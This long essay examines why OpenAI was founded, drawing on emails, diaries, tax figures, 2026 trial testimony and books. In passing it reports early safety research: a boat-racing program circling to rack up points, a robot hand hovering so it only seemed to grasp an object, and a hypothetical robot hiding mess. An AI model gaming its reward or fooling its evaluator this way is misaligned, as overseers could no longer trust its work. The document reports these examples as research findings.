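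The announcement named nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business. None of them got equity. They could deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about his deductions at the trial. But a deduction offsets only part of a gift, so Musk would still have been richer if he had kept the money.

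Some donors might have profited indirectly. Tesla needed AI for its cars, Amazon rented out the computers that AI researchers use, and Y Combinator's start-ups could have built products on free research. However, their competitors could have used the same research, so indirect profit was a weak reason to fund it.

No one seems to have had a product in mind either. Altman later recalled, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, that OpenAI began with no product ideas and no real expectation of ever having revenue. He had some reason to exaggerate, since the story makes his later success look more impressive, but nothing in the 2015 emails contradicts it. Musk came closest to a business plan when he wrote in November 2015 that the laboratory should aim to earn more than it spent "at some point".

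### What the researchers gave up

Brockman described OpenAI's pay in an email to Musk on 21 February 2016, ten weeks after the launch. He had offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers and suggested raising salaries by between $100,000 and $200,000. Altman thought the team was "motivated by the mission", but wanted to show that OpenAI would take care of them. The next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked each of them to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers.

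In their drafts of the announcement, Musk and Altman both warned that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". In the published version, this became "the work is difficult".

Some researchers gave up much more than others. The table combines the figures in Brockman's email with those from OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, which Metz (2018) reported in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*.

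| Researcher | Pay at OpenAI | Pay available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $275,000 a year, plus Y Combinator stock | $250,000 a year in total at DeepMind, which he thought he could negotiate up to $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | $275,000 a year, plus Y Combinator stock | About $1.25 million a year at Facebook |
| Ian Goodfellow | More than $800,000 from March to December 2016 | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google |
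| Ilya Sutskever | More than $1.9 million in 2016 | Several times what he accepted, by his own account |

Zaremba turned down a verbal offer from Facebook of nearly a million dollars a year. Schulman gave up little or nothing once OpenAI raised his salary.

Goodfellow was not a founder, but his case shows how the policy changed. Brockman had planned to give him the same terms as the founding team. He told Musk that Goodfellow was not mainly concerned with money but wanted to be able to afford a house in the San Francisco Bay Area. Musk replied that OpenAI should offer more. Including a signing bonus, OpenAI paid Goodfellow more in ten months than Google had been paying him per year. He went back to Google after eleven months.

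Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted, and that others had done the same. This is his own account of his sacrifice, but Brockman's private email also mentions "the numbers they threw at Ilya", meaning Google's offers. Sutskever evidently valued something above the extra money. It was not necessarily safety, since he was also getting a laboratory to direct and colleagues he liked. He was still well paid at $1.9 million, about eleven times the salary in Brockman's first offers.

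### Start-up pay without a start-up

The founders also looked for ways to make the researchers rich. In his first email to Musk, Altman suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology while its staff got "startup-like compensation if it works". Start-ups typically pay modest salaries plus shares, which may be worth a fortune if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails.

A nonprofit has no shares to give, so by June Altman planned to offer researchers a competitive salary and equity in Y Combinator. In May he had wanted them to profit if their AI worked, but now he wrote that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build, which should eliminate some of the conflict". He presumably meant that people who would get rich by releasing an AI have a reason to overlook its dangers.

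The Y Combinator stock is therefore one of the few parts of Altman's plan that could have made the laboratory safer. It was also a convenient way to compete for staff. It did not remove the conflict completely, because start-ups that Y Combinator had invested in might have profited from the laboratory's work.

Brockman's email shows what the stock might have been worth. Each founding researcher got 0.25 per cent of Y Combinator, and newer recruits could take a $125,000 bonus as 0.12 per cent. Brockman assumed that nobody could sell the stock for eight years and marked its value down by 20 per cent for each year of waiting. Undoing the markdown gives its expected value at the end:

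$125,000 / 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000

He rounded this to $750,000 and said it sounded much more impressive than $125,000. By the same method, a founding researcher's stock was worth about $260,000 in 2016 and might sell for more than $1.5 million eight years later. Y Combinator's existing owners, presumably including Altman, would have borne the cost, though Y Combinator might have gained prestige from the laboratory.

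Musk objected to this arrangement on 20 November 2015. He wrote that combining Y Combinator stock with a salary from a nonprofit "muddies the alignment of incentives", and that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corporation, the usual form of a large American company, can issue shares, pay dividends and be bought by another company. If OpenAI had been one, success would have enriched its staff and investors, very likely including Musk. He did not say who should own the company or what the nonprofit would do.

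Altman didn't want the researchers' wealth to depend on what they built, while Musk seems to have wanted it to. Musk's approach makes sense for a laboratory trying to catch up with Google, since people work harder for a company they partly own, but Altman's is better for one that might have to hold back a dangerous invention.

OpenAI later used Musk's email to open its case that he had wanted a for-profit company. The email shows that he had no objection in principle to making a profit from AI, but it is poor evidence that he hoped to make one himself, because he gave a different reason for the idea and soon dropped it. In an email probably sent two days later, he suggested the name "Freemind" and said he wanted an "independent, pure play 501c3", with any surplus going into its cash reserves. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises that exchange.

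Musk also suggested paying staff a cash bonus that they could convert into stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX. He wrote that he could "pretty much do what I want" with SpaceX stock because the company was private. Giving researchers SpaceX stock would have enriched them at the expense of the company's owners, including Musk. It would also have given the researchers an interest in SpaceX's success, so it probably would have muddied their incentives at least as much as Altman's plan.

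The email about the C corporation is more damaging to Musk's later account of why OpenAI was a nonprofit. He told the jury in 2026 that the reasons were safety and his wish to keep companies like Google from controlling AI. Under cross-examination he said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and admitted that this applied to his own company, xAI (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). If he already believed this in November 2015, it is odd that he suggested a C corporation and mentioned only incentives.

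### Altman's joke about the end of the world

While planning the laboratory, Altman was also thinking about the money others would make from AI. He told an audience at an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

Weinberger (2015) originally reported the remark in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*. The Future of Life Institute repeated it on 6 June 2015 in a post by Galef (2015), *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, so Altman probably made the remark within two weeks of his first email to Musk.

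He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Without those statements, the remark sounds as if he expected a catastrophe and planned to make money until it arrived. The Future of Life Institute regarded him as an ally and chose the investment for its headline.

Altman was speaking to entertain. In the same interview he said the whole economy was in a "mega-bubble" and that people worry too much about dramatic dangers, such as a nuclear meltdown, and too little about dull ones, such as smoke from a coal plant. Still, the joke fits his essays, in which he had warned about AI without suggesting that anyone stop investing in it. He evidently saw no contradiction between fearing AI and profiting from it. The remark does not explain why he wanted a nonprofit laboratory,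 though, because Y Combinator could have invested in "great companies" without one.

### Where the $1 billion came from

Musk suggested the $1 billion figure in the announcement. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024). In October, Altman was still looking for donors, and he expected Zuckerberg to refuse because Facebook had its own AI laboratory.

On 22 November, after reading Brockman's draft, Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

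Musk was thinking about how the number would sound. The founders wrote in the announcement that they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. OpenAI spent about $11 million in its first year, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits for its 52 employees. At that rate, $100 million would have lasted nine years and $1 billion about ninety. But a researcher deciding whether to leave Google would want to know that the laboratory would survive, and a large promise gave some reassurance at no immediate cost.

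The donors paid far less than $1 billion. OpenAI says the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, which suggests a total of around $135 million. Musk claimed in 2023 that he had given $100 million, but when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him at the trial, he answered, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." He said he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

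Reports also differ on when Musk gave the money. Ortutay reports that he gave the $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, while Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) gives the dates as 2016 to 2020. They may be counting different payments, since Musk made quarterly donations and also paid the rent on OpenAI's office.

OpenAI's lawyers accused Musk of failing to honour a $1 billion pledge. This is a little unfair, because the announcement attributed the commitment to all the donors together, and the others also gave much less than it implied. Musk had privately promised to make up any shortfall, and he did not. But he testified that no contract set the terms of his donation (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*, 2026), so the promise probably bound him only morally.

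Musk had complained about the other donors long before the lawsuit. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash. "There are all these names on the website and they haven't contributed," he said. If he had given $38 million by then, the others had given only about $16 million. He also complained that Gates had not even visited the office.

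Brockman was one of the people named on the website. In 2015 he had pledged $100,000 in order to attract other donors, and he admitted at the trial that he never paid it.

Musk gave $38 million to an organisation in which he owned nothing, which is evidence against profit as his motive. Several other donors gave less than they had promised, which suggests that they liked the idea of OpenAI more than they feared what would happen without it. Donors who thought that AI might soon end the world, and that OpenAI could prevent it, would have had good reason to give the full amount.

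### The mission as a hiring advantage

OpenAI's mission saved it money on pay. Metz wrote that the laboratory appealed to idealists by telling recruits it would share much of its work and avoid creating technology that could endanger people. In February 2016 Brockman offered $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000 to an engineer who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. If the engineer had accepted, the mission, the colleagues and the freedom to publish would together have saved OpenAI about half a million dollars a year.

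Brockman considered telling him to join only "if he's excited enough to take that kind of paycut". Low pay can select for people who believe in the work, but an employer who offers it also has a financial interest in thinking so.

The mission also helped with suppliers. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for an early unit of a new supercomputer. He stressed that OpenAI had no connection with Tesla and was a nonprofit trying to develop "safe AGI". He added that he hoped it was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang promised OpenAI one of the first units.

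None of this shows that the founders were pretending, since sincere people would have used the same arguments. Sutskever recommended openness partly "for recruitment purposes", but he could also have believed it was good for the world. Any sacrifices the founders made for the mission would be better evidence of their sincerity.

Being a nonprofit put OpenAI at a disadvantage in hiring, because Google and Facebook paid their researchers largely in stock and OpenAI could not issue any. The founders had to borrow shares from Altman's firm or Musk's to make up for it, and Musk had noticed the problem before the launch. A group that cared only about hiring would probably have set up an ordinary company with a noble mission statement. The founders did leave Altman's rule about dangerous releases out of the bylaws, where it would have done them little harm, but recruits were unlikely to read the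 bylaws.

### The wish to lead an important project

People who don't want money from a project may still want to run it, or to be known for having run it. Making the project a nonprofit does nothing to limit this motive and may strengthen it, because people are likely to admire someone who gives away a powerful technology more than someone who sells it.

A founder who wants profit will insist on equity and keep discoveries secret, while one who wants status will care about who leads the laboratory, whose name is attached to it and whether it wins. By that test, status explains more of what the founders did in 2015 than profit does.

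In his June plan, Altman put himself and four billionaires in the group that would govern the first general AI. He was 30 and much less famous than most of them. Sutskever went from being one of many research scientists at Google to directing a laboratory. Fortune (2015) wrote the following week that the "feel-good effort" also hinted at the priorities of some of the biggest names in Silicon Valley. Most of these people had so far contributed little besides their names.

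Musk's case is less clear. In November he wrote that he would have to "bite the bullet" and admit that he was really involved, so he had apparently hoped to stay in the background. But according to OpenAI's lawyers, he would become more involved only if the laboratory did not operate under Y Combinator. He also cared about OpenAI's image. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on the condition that it also promote Microsoft's products. Musk was willing to risk the $50 million discount rather than have OpenAI appear to advertise for Microsoft. He replied that this made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft agreed to drop the requirement.

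Status is hard to separate from fear as a motive, because the more dangerous AI is, the more important the person who makes it safe becomes. Someone who believed Bostrom would have thought leading the right laboratory was among the most important jobs in history. Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute for safety research in January, and he could have acted on the same fear less conspicuously by giving it more. Instead he gave nearly four times the amount of his January gift to a laboratory he co-chaired.

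## Later evidence about the founders' motives

The founders' promises in 2015 required little of most of them, so their later behaviour is a stronger test of their motives. Only some of that behaviour is evidence about the founding. If OpenAI neglected safety in 2016, when it had no investors and no product, that counts against the idea that its founders started it out of fear of AI. OpenAI took Microsoft's money in 2019, but the founders may have changed their minds by then.

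### Safety research in the first eighteen months

On 20 June 2016 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's technical goals. They wanted to measure progress towards general AI, build a household robot, build an agent that understood language, and train a single agent to play many different games. They described the mission as building safe AI, but none of the goals was about safety.

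The next day OpenAI announced its part in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. They imagined a cleaning robot and asked how it might cause an accident. It might knock over a vase to save time, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees the dirt. It cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away. It might experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or use methods on a factory floor that were safe only in the office where it learned them. Amodei and his coauthors thought researchers could study these problems on existing systems, without invoking extreme scenarios.

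Only one of the paper's six authors, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI, while three, including Amodei and Olah, worked for Google. Google, whose carelessness Musk feared, was therefore largely responsible for the first well-known safety paper with OpenAI's name on it.

Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI that summer and led its safety research. Christiano, whose ideas Bostrom had presented in Puerto Rico, joined early in 2017. In December 2016 Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark described a program that had learned a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The program drove its boat in circles in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. The boat kept hitting the same few targets and repeatedly caught fire, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

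In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a partial remedy. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict these choices and scored the robot, which trained to raise its score. The robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code, from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The method could also go wrong, as when a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. Three of the six authors worked at DeepMind, including its co-founder Legg, so the two laboratories were cooperating on safety while Musk was worrying about which of them would win.

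This was serious work on the control problem, but only a handful of OpenAI's 50 or so employees did it, and outsiders had to push for it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a say in how OpenAI approached safety and governance, so it presumably did not think the founders' good intentions were enough.

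Sutskever's progress reports to Musk, which OpenAI published in 2024, contain even less about safety. The first, dated 12 June 2017, covers computing power, the video game Dota 2, robotics and "self-play", in which copies of a program improve by competing with one another. It does not mention the study of human preferences, which appeared the same day. The report of 12 July has one item related to safety, a defence against images subtly altered to fool an AI. Sutskever promised to "completely solve" that problem by the end of August, but OpenAI did not.

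Sutskever was enthusiastic about self-play because programs win by becoming "more and more intelligent, without bound". Two years earlier, Altman had warned that somebody might tell a program to survive and reproduce. A contest among ever cleverer programs carries a similar danger, which Sutskever did not mention. His reports are weak evidence of how the staff spent their time and better evidence of what he thought Musk wanted to hear, because he was choosing news for an impatient donor.

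The founders' conduct in these eighteen months is directly relevant to their motives, because nobody yet had shares to protect. It suggests that they cared about safety enough to hire for it but did not organise the laboratory around it, although Altman had called it "a first-class requirement".

### The estimate that AGI would cost billions

In the July report, Sutskever argued that AI breakthroughs had always come from models that took between seven and ten days to train. He said researchers lose track of experiments that take longer, so the speed of their computers limits what they can discover. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000. The expansion would cost $12 million in hardware and $5–6 million to run for a year, more than OpenAI had spent in all of 2016. He thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware.

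Sutskever also listed what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building "safe AGI": the best results every year, more processors, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". None of these would make an AI safe, though he seems to have thought that building AGI first would let OpenAI set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That is a real argument about safety if one trusts whoever builds it first. But an overwhelming advantage for one lab conflicts with Altman and Brockman's earlier claim that many equal AIs would keep one another in check.

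The estimate explains why OpenAI changed, and it also helps to rule out the theory that the founders always meant to turn their charity into a company. In February 2016, Sutskever had told Musk that large clusters of computers mattered less than powerful ideas, which came from top people. If he believed that, a nonprofit with good researchers and modest funds was a reasonable plan in 2015.

By the summer of 2017 all the main founders were considering a for-profit company. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be any longer. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and wrote that it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage plan in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of the year, then a for-profit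 company that also made hardware, and eventually a government project, with question marks in place of a date for the last stage.

### Musk's terms

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders spent six weeks negotiating over a company.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50 and 60 per cent. According to OpenAI, he said he did not care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He had also begun to treat the laboratory as a resource for his other businesses, something Brockman had worried about before joining. OpenAI says that early in 2017 Musk asked it to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving system.

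Musk's description of his plan is milder than OpenAI's summary of it. On 13 September he wrote to Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12, or to 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". His four seats out of 16 would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had invited to the board was against them, "we should probably lose".

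Under the rules Musk proposed, a new director could join the board only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could therefore block every newcomer, which would let him keep his majority for as long as he liked. He may well have meant to give it up, but the rules did not require him to.

Musk's demand in 2017 resembles his reported attempt to buy DeepMind in 2013. If that story is true, he wanted to own the leading AI laboratory both before and after OpenAI was founded, which makes it harder to believe that he objected in 2015 to anyone at all having such power. But in 2015 he accepted a nonprofit that gave him no shares and no majority on the board, and he paid most of its bills. He seems to have been content without formal control while the project was small and relied on him for money.

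### The letter of 20 September 2017

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. According to notes that Zilis sent Musk in August, they were willing to let him have nearly full control for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Their firmest condition was a guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI once it existed.

On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", said they feared it too, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to build a company in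 which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They said OpenAI's purpose was to make the future good and avoid such a dictatorship.

This document is among the best later evidence about the founding, because two founders were privately telling a third what they all supposedly already believed, and doing so was likely to lose them their largest donor. The purpose they described was the one in the concentration argument, and the passage doesn't mention a machine that nobody controls.

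Sutskever, at least, also had the other danger in mind. On a call with Musk earlier that month, according to notes published by OpenAI, he suggested that the new company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, and "friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for a machine whose goals are good for people. Sutskever had evidently absorbed the ideas of the people he met in Puerto Rico, though it is unclear from the remark when he did so.

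Brockman and Sutskever also admitted in the letter that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because it had seemed so hubristic. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. If that was true of them in 2017, it was probably at least as true in 2015, and it would explain how they could talk about the fate of humanity and still leave Altman's safety rule out of the bylaws. They also admitted that the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions. Nobody had offered them such a return in 2015, so this second admission is much weaker evidence about the founding.

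They wrote to Altman that they did not understand his "cost function", a programmer's term for what a system is designed to minimise, and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?"

At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what those goals were, and Altman answered that he had been thinking of running for governor of California (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The answer undermines any account in which fear of AI was his only concern in 2017, since running for governor would be an odd choice for someone who thought AGI might decide humanity's future within a few years. But he could have been both ambitious and worried, and he might have thought a governor could regulate AI. The episode is weak evidence about his motives in 2015, though it shows that people who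 had worked with him daily since then still could not tell what he wanted. In the same letter, they also praised him, calling his answers "deep and correct" and saying he had stood his ground on the control of AGI when they had not.

Nine minutes after the letter arrived, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He may have had a financial reason, because Zilis reported after talking to him that Karnofsky had been "irked" by the move towards a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

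Musk then tried to merge the laboratory into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018. Three weeks before he left, Brockman sent him a plan for OpenAI's future. It contained the plainest statement of the loss-of-control argument in the founders' published emails: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman wrote that OpenAI should put "increasing effort" into the control problem and should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He made these points under the heading "Moral high ground", and called the moral high ground the laboratory's "biggest tool". He also expected to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years.

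### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept a private journal, and the court case made it public. The part covering the six weeks of negotiation runs to about a hundred typed pages, according to Piedmont Exedra. He told the jury that the journal was a "stream of thought" in which he puzzled things out and sometimes contradicted himself. Both sides quoted it selectively.

The best-known line is from August 2017, when Brockman was comparing the nonprofit with a company: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers presented it as proof of greed. Brockman said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Local News Matters reported that he had put no money into the for-profit company and that his stake was worth close to $30 billion by the trial. It also reported that when Molo asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, Brockman said he had not.

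The line shows that in 2017 Brockman wanted to be very rich. It is much weaker evidence that he hoped to get rich from OpenAI when he joined in 2015, since the organisation could not give him shares. He could have stayed at Stripe or started his own company.

The other disputed passages come from notes dated 6 November 2017, after the talks had failed.

| What Brockman wrote | Musk's lawyers' reading | OpenAI's reading |
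|---|---|---|
| "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" | He was hiding a plan to create a for-profit company | He was refusing to make a promise that he might later break |
| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" | He knew that what he later did was wrong | He was giving a reason not to remove Musk from the board, and Musk stayed |
| Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" | He admitted deceiving Musk | He was worrying about accepting Musk's terms, which he never did |

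OpenAI has the better case on the first passage. A few lines later Brockman wrote that if they professed commitment and switched three months afterwards, "then it was a lie", which suggests he was trying not to lie. The second passage supports the two sides more evenly. Brockman thought it would be wrong to convert the charity without Musk, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm without him in 2019. But by then Musk had resigned and, by OpenAI's account, had told the staff to go ahead and raise billions. In the third passage, the word "correctly" is hard to explain away. OpenAI's statement that nobody ever lied to Musk may be literally true but omit what made Brockman uneasy.

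One remark in the same notes bears more closely than the rest on why the founders started the laboratory. Zilis had said that of course Musk would not risk his personal fortune on OpenAI, because he would not give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, the notes continue, "then why not?" Musk had told Altman in November 2015 that "action should follow belief". By that standard his belief had limits, although he had given far more than anyone else named in the announcement.

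### What the founders told the jury

The jurors heard little about the fear of AI because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, which was about promises and money. Stuart Russell, who testified as an expert for Musk, could discuss only dangers such as unemployment, disinformation and the race between companies. The concentration argument may therefore have mattered less to the founders, relative to the loss-of-control argument, than the testimony suggests.

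Altman testified on 12 May 2026. He described himself as a "nerdy kid" who had liked science fiction, and said he did not think one person should control AGI. Musk had promised in 2017 that his control would be temporary, but Altman had not believed him. Altman's account was also OpenAI's defence, but it agrees with the 2017 letter and with his June 2015 plan, which spread control among five people.

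Molo attacked Altman's honesty. Four witnesses, including Sutskever, had said under oath that Altman lied to people or misled them. Molo listed them and asked Altman whether he agreed, and Altman said he did not. Most of their complaints concerned his conduct as chief executive many years after the founding, but they are a reason to trust his 2015 emails more than his memories of them. Molo also got Altman to agree that when they planned OpenAI, Musk was one of the country's most respected innovators, while Altman had had only modest success in building a company. Altman therefore had much to gain from founding OpenAI with Musk, whatever he thought of AI.

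The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI* quotes Brockman as saying that "solving for the mission" had always been his primary motivation. Questioned by OpenAI's own lawyer, he recalled Musk saying that Hassabis must not become the "Dictator of AGI", and said he had come to feel the same about Musk. He described a meeting in August 2017 at which Musk stormed round the table and Brockman thought Musk was about to hit him. Brockman was defending a $30 billion fortune, but the letter he and Sutskever wrote at the time supports his main point.

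OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's company xAI to argue that he was suing a competitor. On 30 April they asked whether xAI had trained its chatbot, Grok, on the output of OpenAI's models. Musk said this was general practice among AI companies and, when they pressed him, answered "Partly". Russell had testified that the value of AGI gives companies a reason to treat safety as secondary. Russell agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if he too was building AGI.

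Although Musk's work at xAI is good evidence of hypocrisy in 2026, it does little to show that he was insincere in 2015. A person can start a charity because he fears a monopoly, lose control of it, and then start a company out of pride. Still, his decision to build a closely held AI company suggests, as his demands in 2017 had, that he objected less to concentrated power when he held it.

### What the court decided on 18 May 2026

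Nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), this meant they thought he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he filed. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, but she said substantial evidence supported it and dismissed the case. Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations also failed.

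The court did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached one, or whether they had enriched themselves unjustly. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limits and did not reach the allegations, as The Decoder (2026) noted. Their finding therefore did not support either side's claim about the case. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said it confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", and Musk said the only remaining question was when the defendants had stolen the charity.

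Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a ruling. The appeal would probably concern when he should have sued, and even if he won, a new trial would be about whether promises were broken rather than why anyone had made them.

### How six authors explain the founding

Journalists and biographers had reached their own conclusions before the trial, and each relied on different witnesses.

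Walter Isaacson, who spent two years following Musk for his 2023 biography, describes OpenAI as Musk's response to Page and DeepMind. In his account, Musk and Altman decided over dinner that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few owned by large corporations. The two men gave Steven Levy the same reasoning at the launch, so Musk did not invent it for the biography. But Isaacson got much of the story from Musk, and the emails show Altman playing a larger part in starting the project.

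Cade Metz's account has the advantage of early interviews with the researchers. In the spring of 2016 Wojciech Zaremba told him that the "borderline crazy" sums he had been offered elsewhere had put him off. Zaremba felt that the companies were trying to prevent OpenAI from existing as much as to hire him, and this drew him further towards it. In *Genius Makers* (2021), his history of deep learning, Metz therefore gives considerable weight to researchers who wanted freedom from the big companies. In the Times history of 2023 he and his colleagues emphasised ego as well as fear, since each founder of an AI laboratory believed that he could be trusted with the technology and the others could not. That explanation fits Musk's behaviour in 2017 very well, but it fits Zaremba and Schulman less well because neither was trying to run anything.

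Two writers who have studied Altman closely interpret him differently. Keach Hagey interviewed more than 250 people, including Altman, for *The Optimist* (2025). She presents him as a dealmaker with a long-standing interest in AI, and traces ideas about AI through people he knew, from Yudkowsky to Thiel to DeepMind. Her evidence helps show how Altman encountered these ideas, but it does not establish why he acted on them.

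Karen Hao is more suspicious. For *Empire of AI* (2025) she interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. She points out that Altman's warnings in early 2015 closely followed Musk's language, and treats this as part of how he won Musk over. The resemblance is real, but it could also come from both men having read Bostrom, and Altman sent his drafts to Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser rather than to Musk. Hao is more persuasive about 2017. She reports that Brockman and Sutskever at first preferred Musk as chief executive, and that Altman changed Brockman's mind by suggesting that Musk would be dangerous in charge of AGI. If so, Altman used the fear of concentrated power to get a job he wanted, though he may also have shared that fear.

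Parmy Olson and Sebastian Mallaby both approach OpenAI through the history of DeepMind. In *Supremacy* (2024), Olson pairs the stories of Altman and Hassabis and argues that both began with ideals but gave way to the technology giants that paid for their computers. Her strongest evidence is about DeepMind, whose founders spent years trying to get a more independent legal structure from Google and failed. This supports the OpenAI founders' belief that a safety-minded laboratory inside Google could not stay independent, though most of it happened after 2015, so they could not have known about it. It also suggests that Microsoft's influence after 2019 can be explained without a hidden motive.

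In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby tells the story largely from Hassabis's side, as a betrayal. The book is a useful corrective to Musk's account because it takes seriously Hassabis's hope of bringing the best developers together. But Hassabis was not at the dinner in Menlo Park and did not see the founders' emails until a court released them. His anger is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI affected that hope than of why Altman and Musk wanted their own laboratory.
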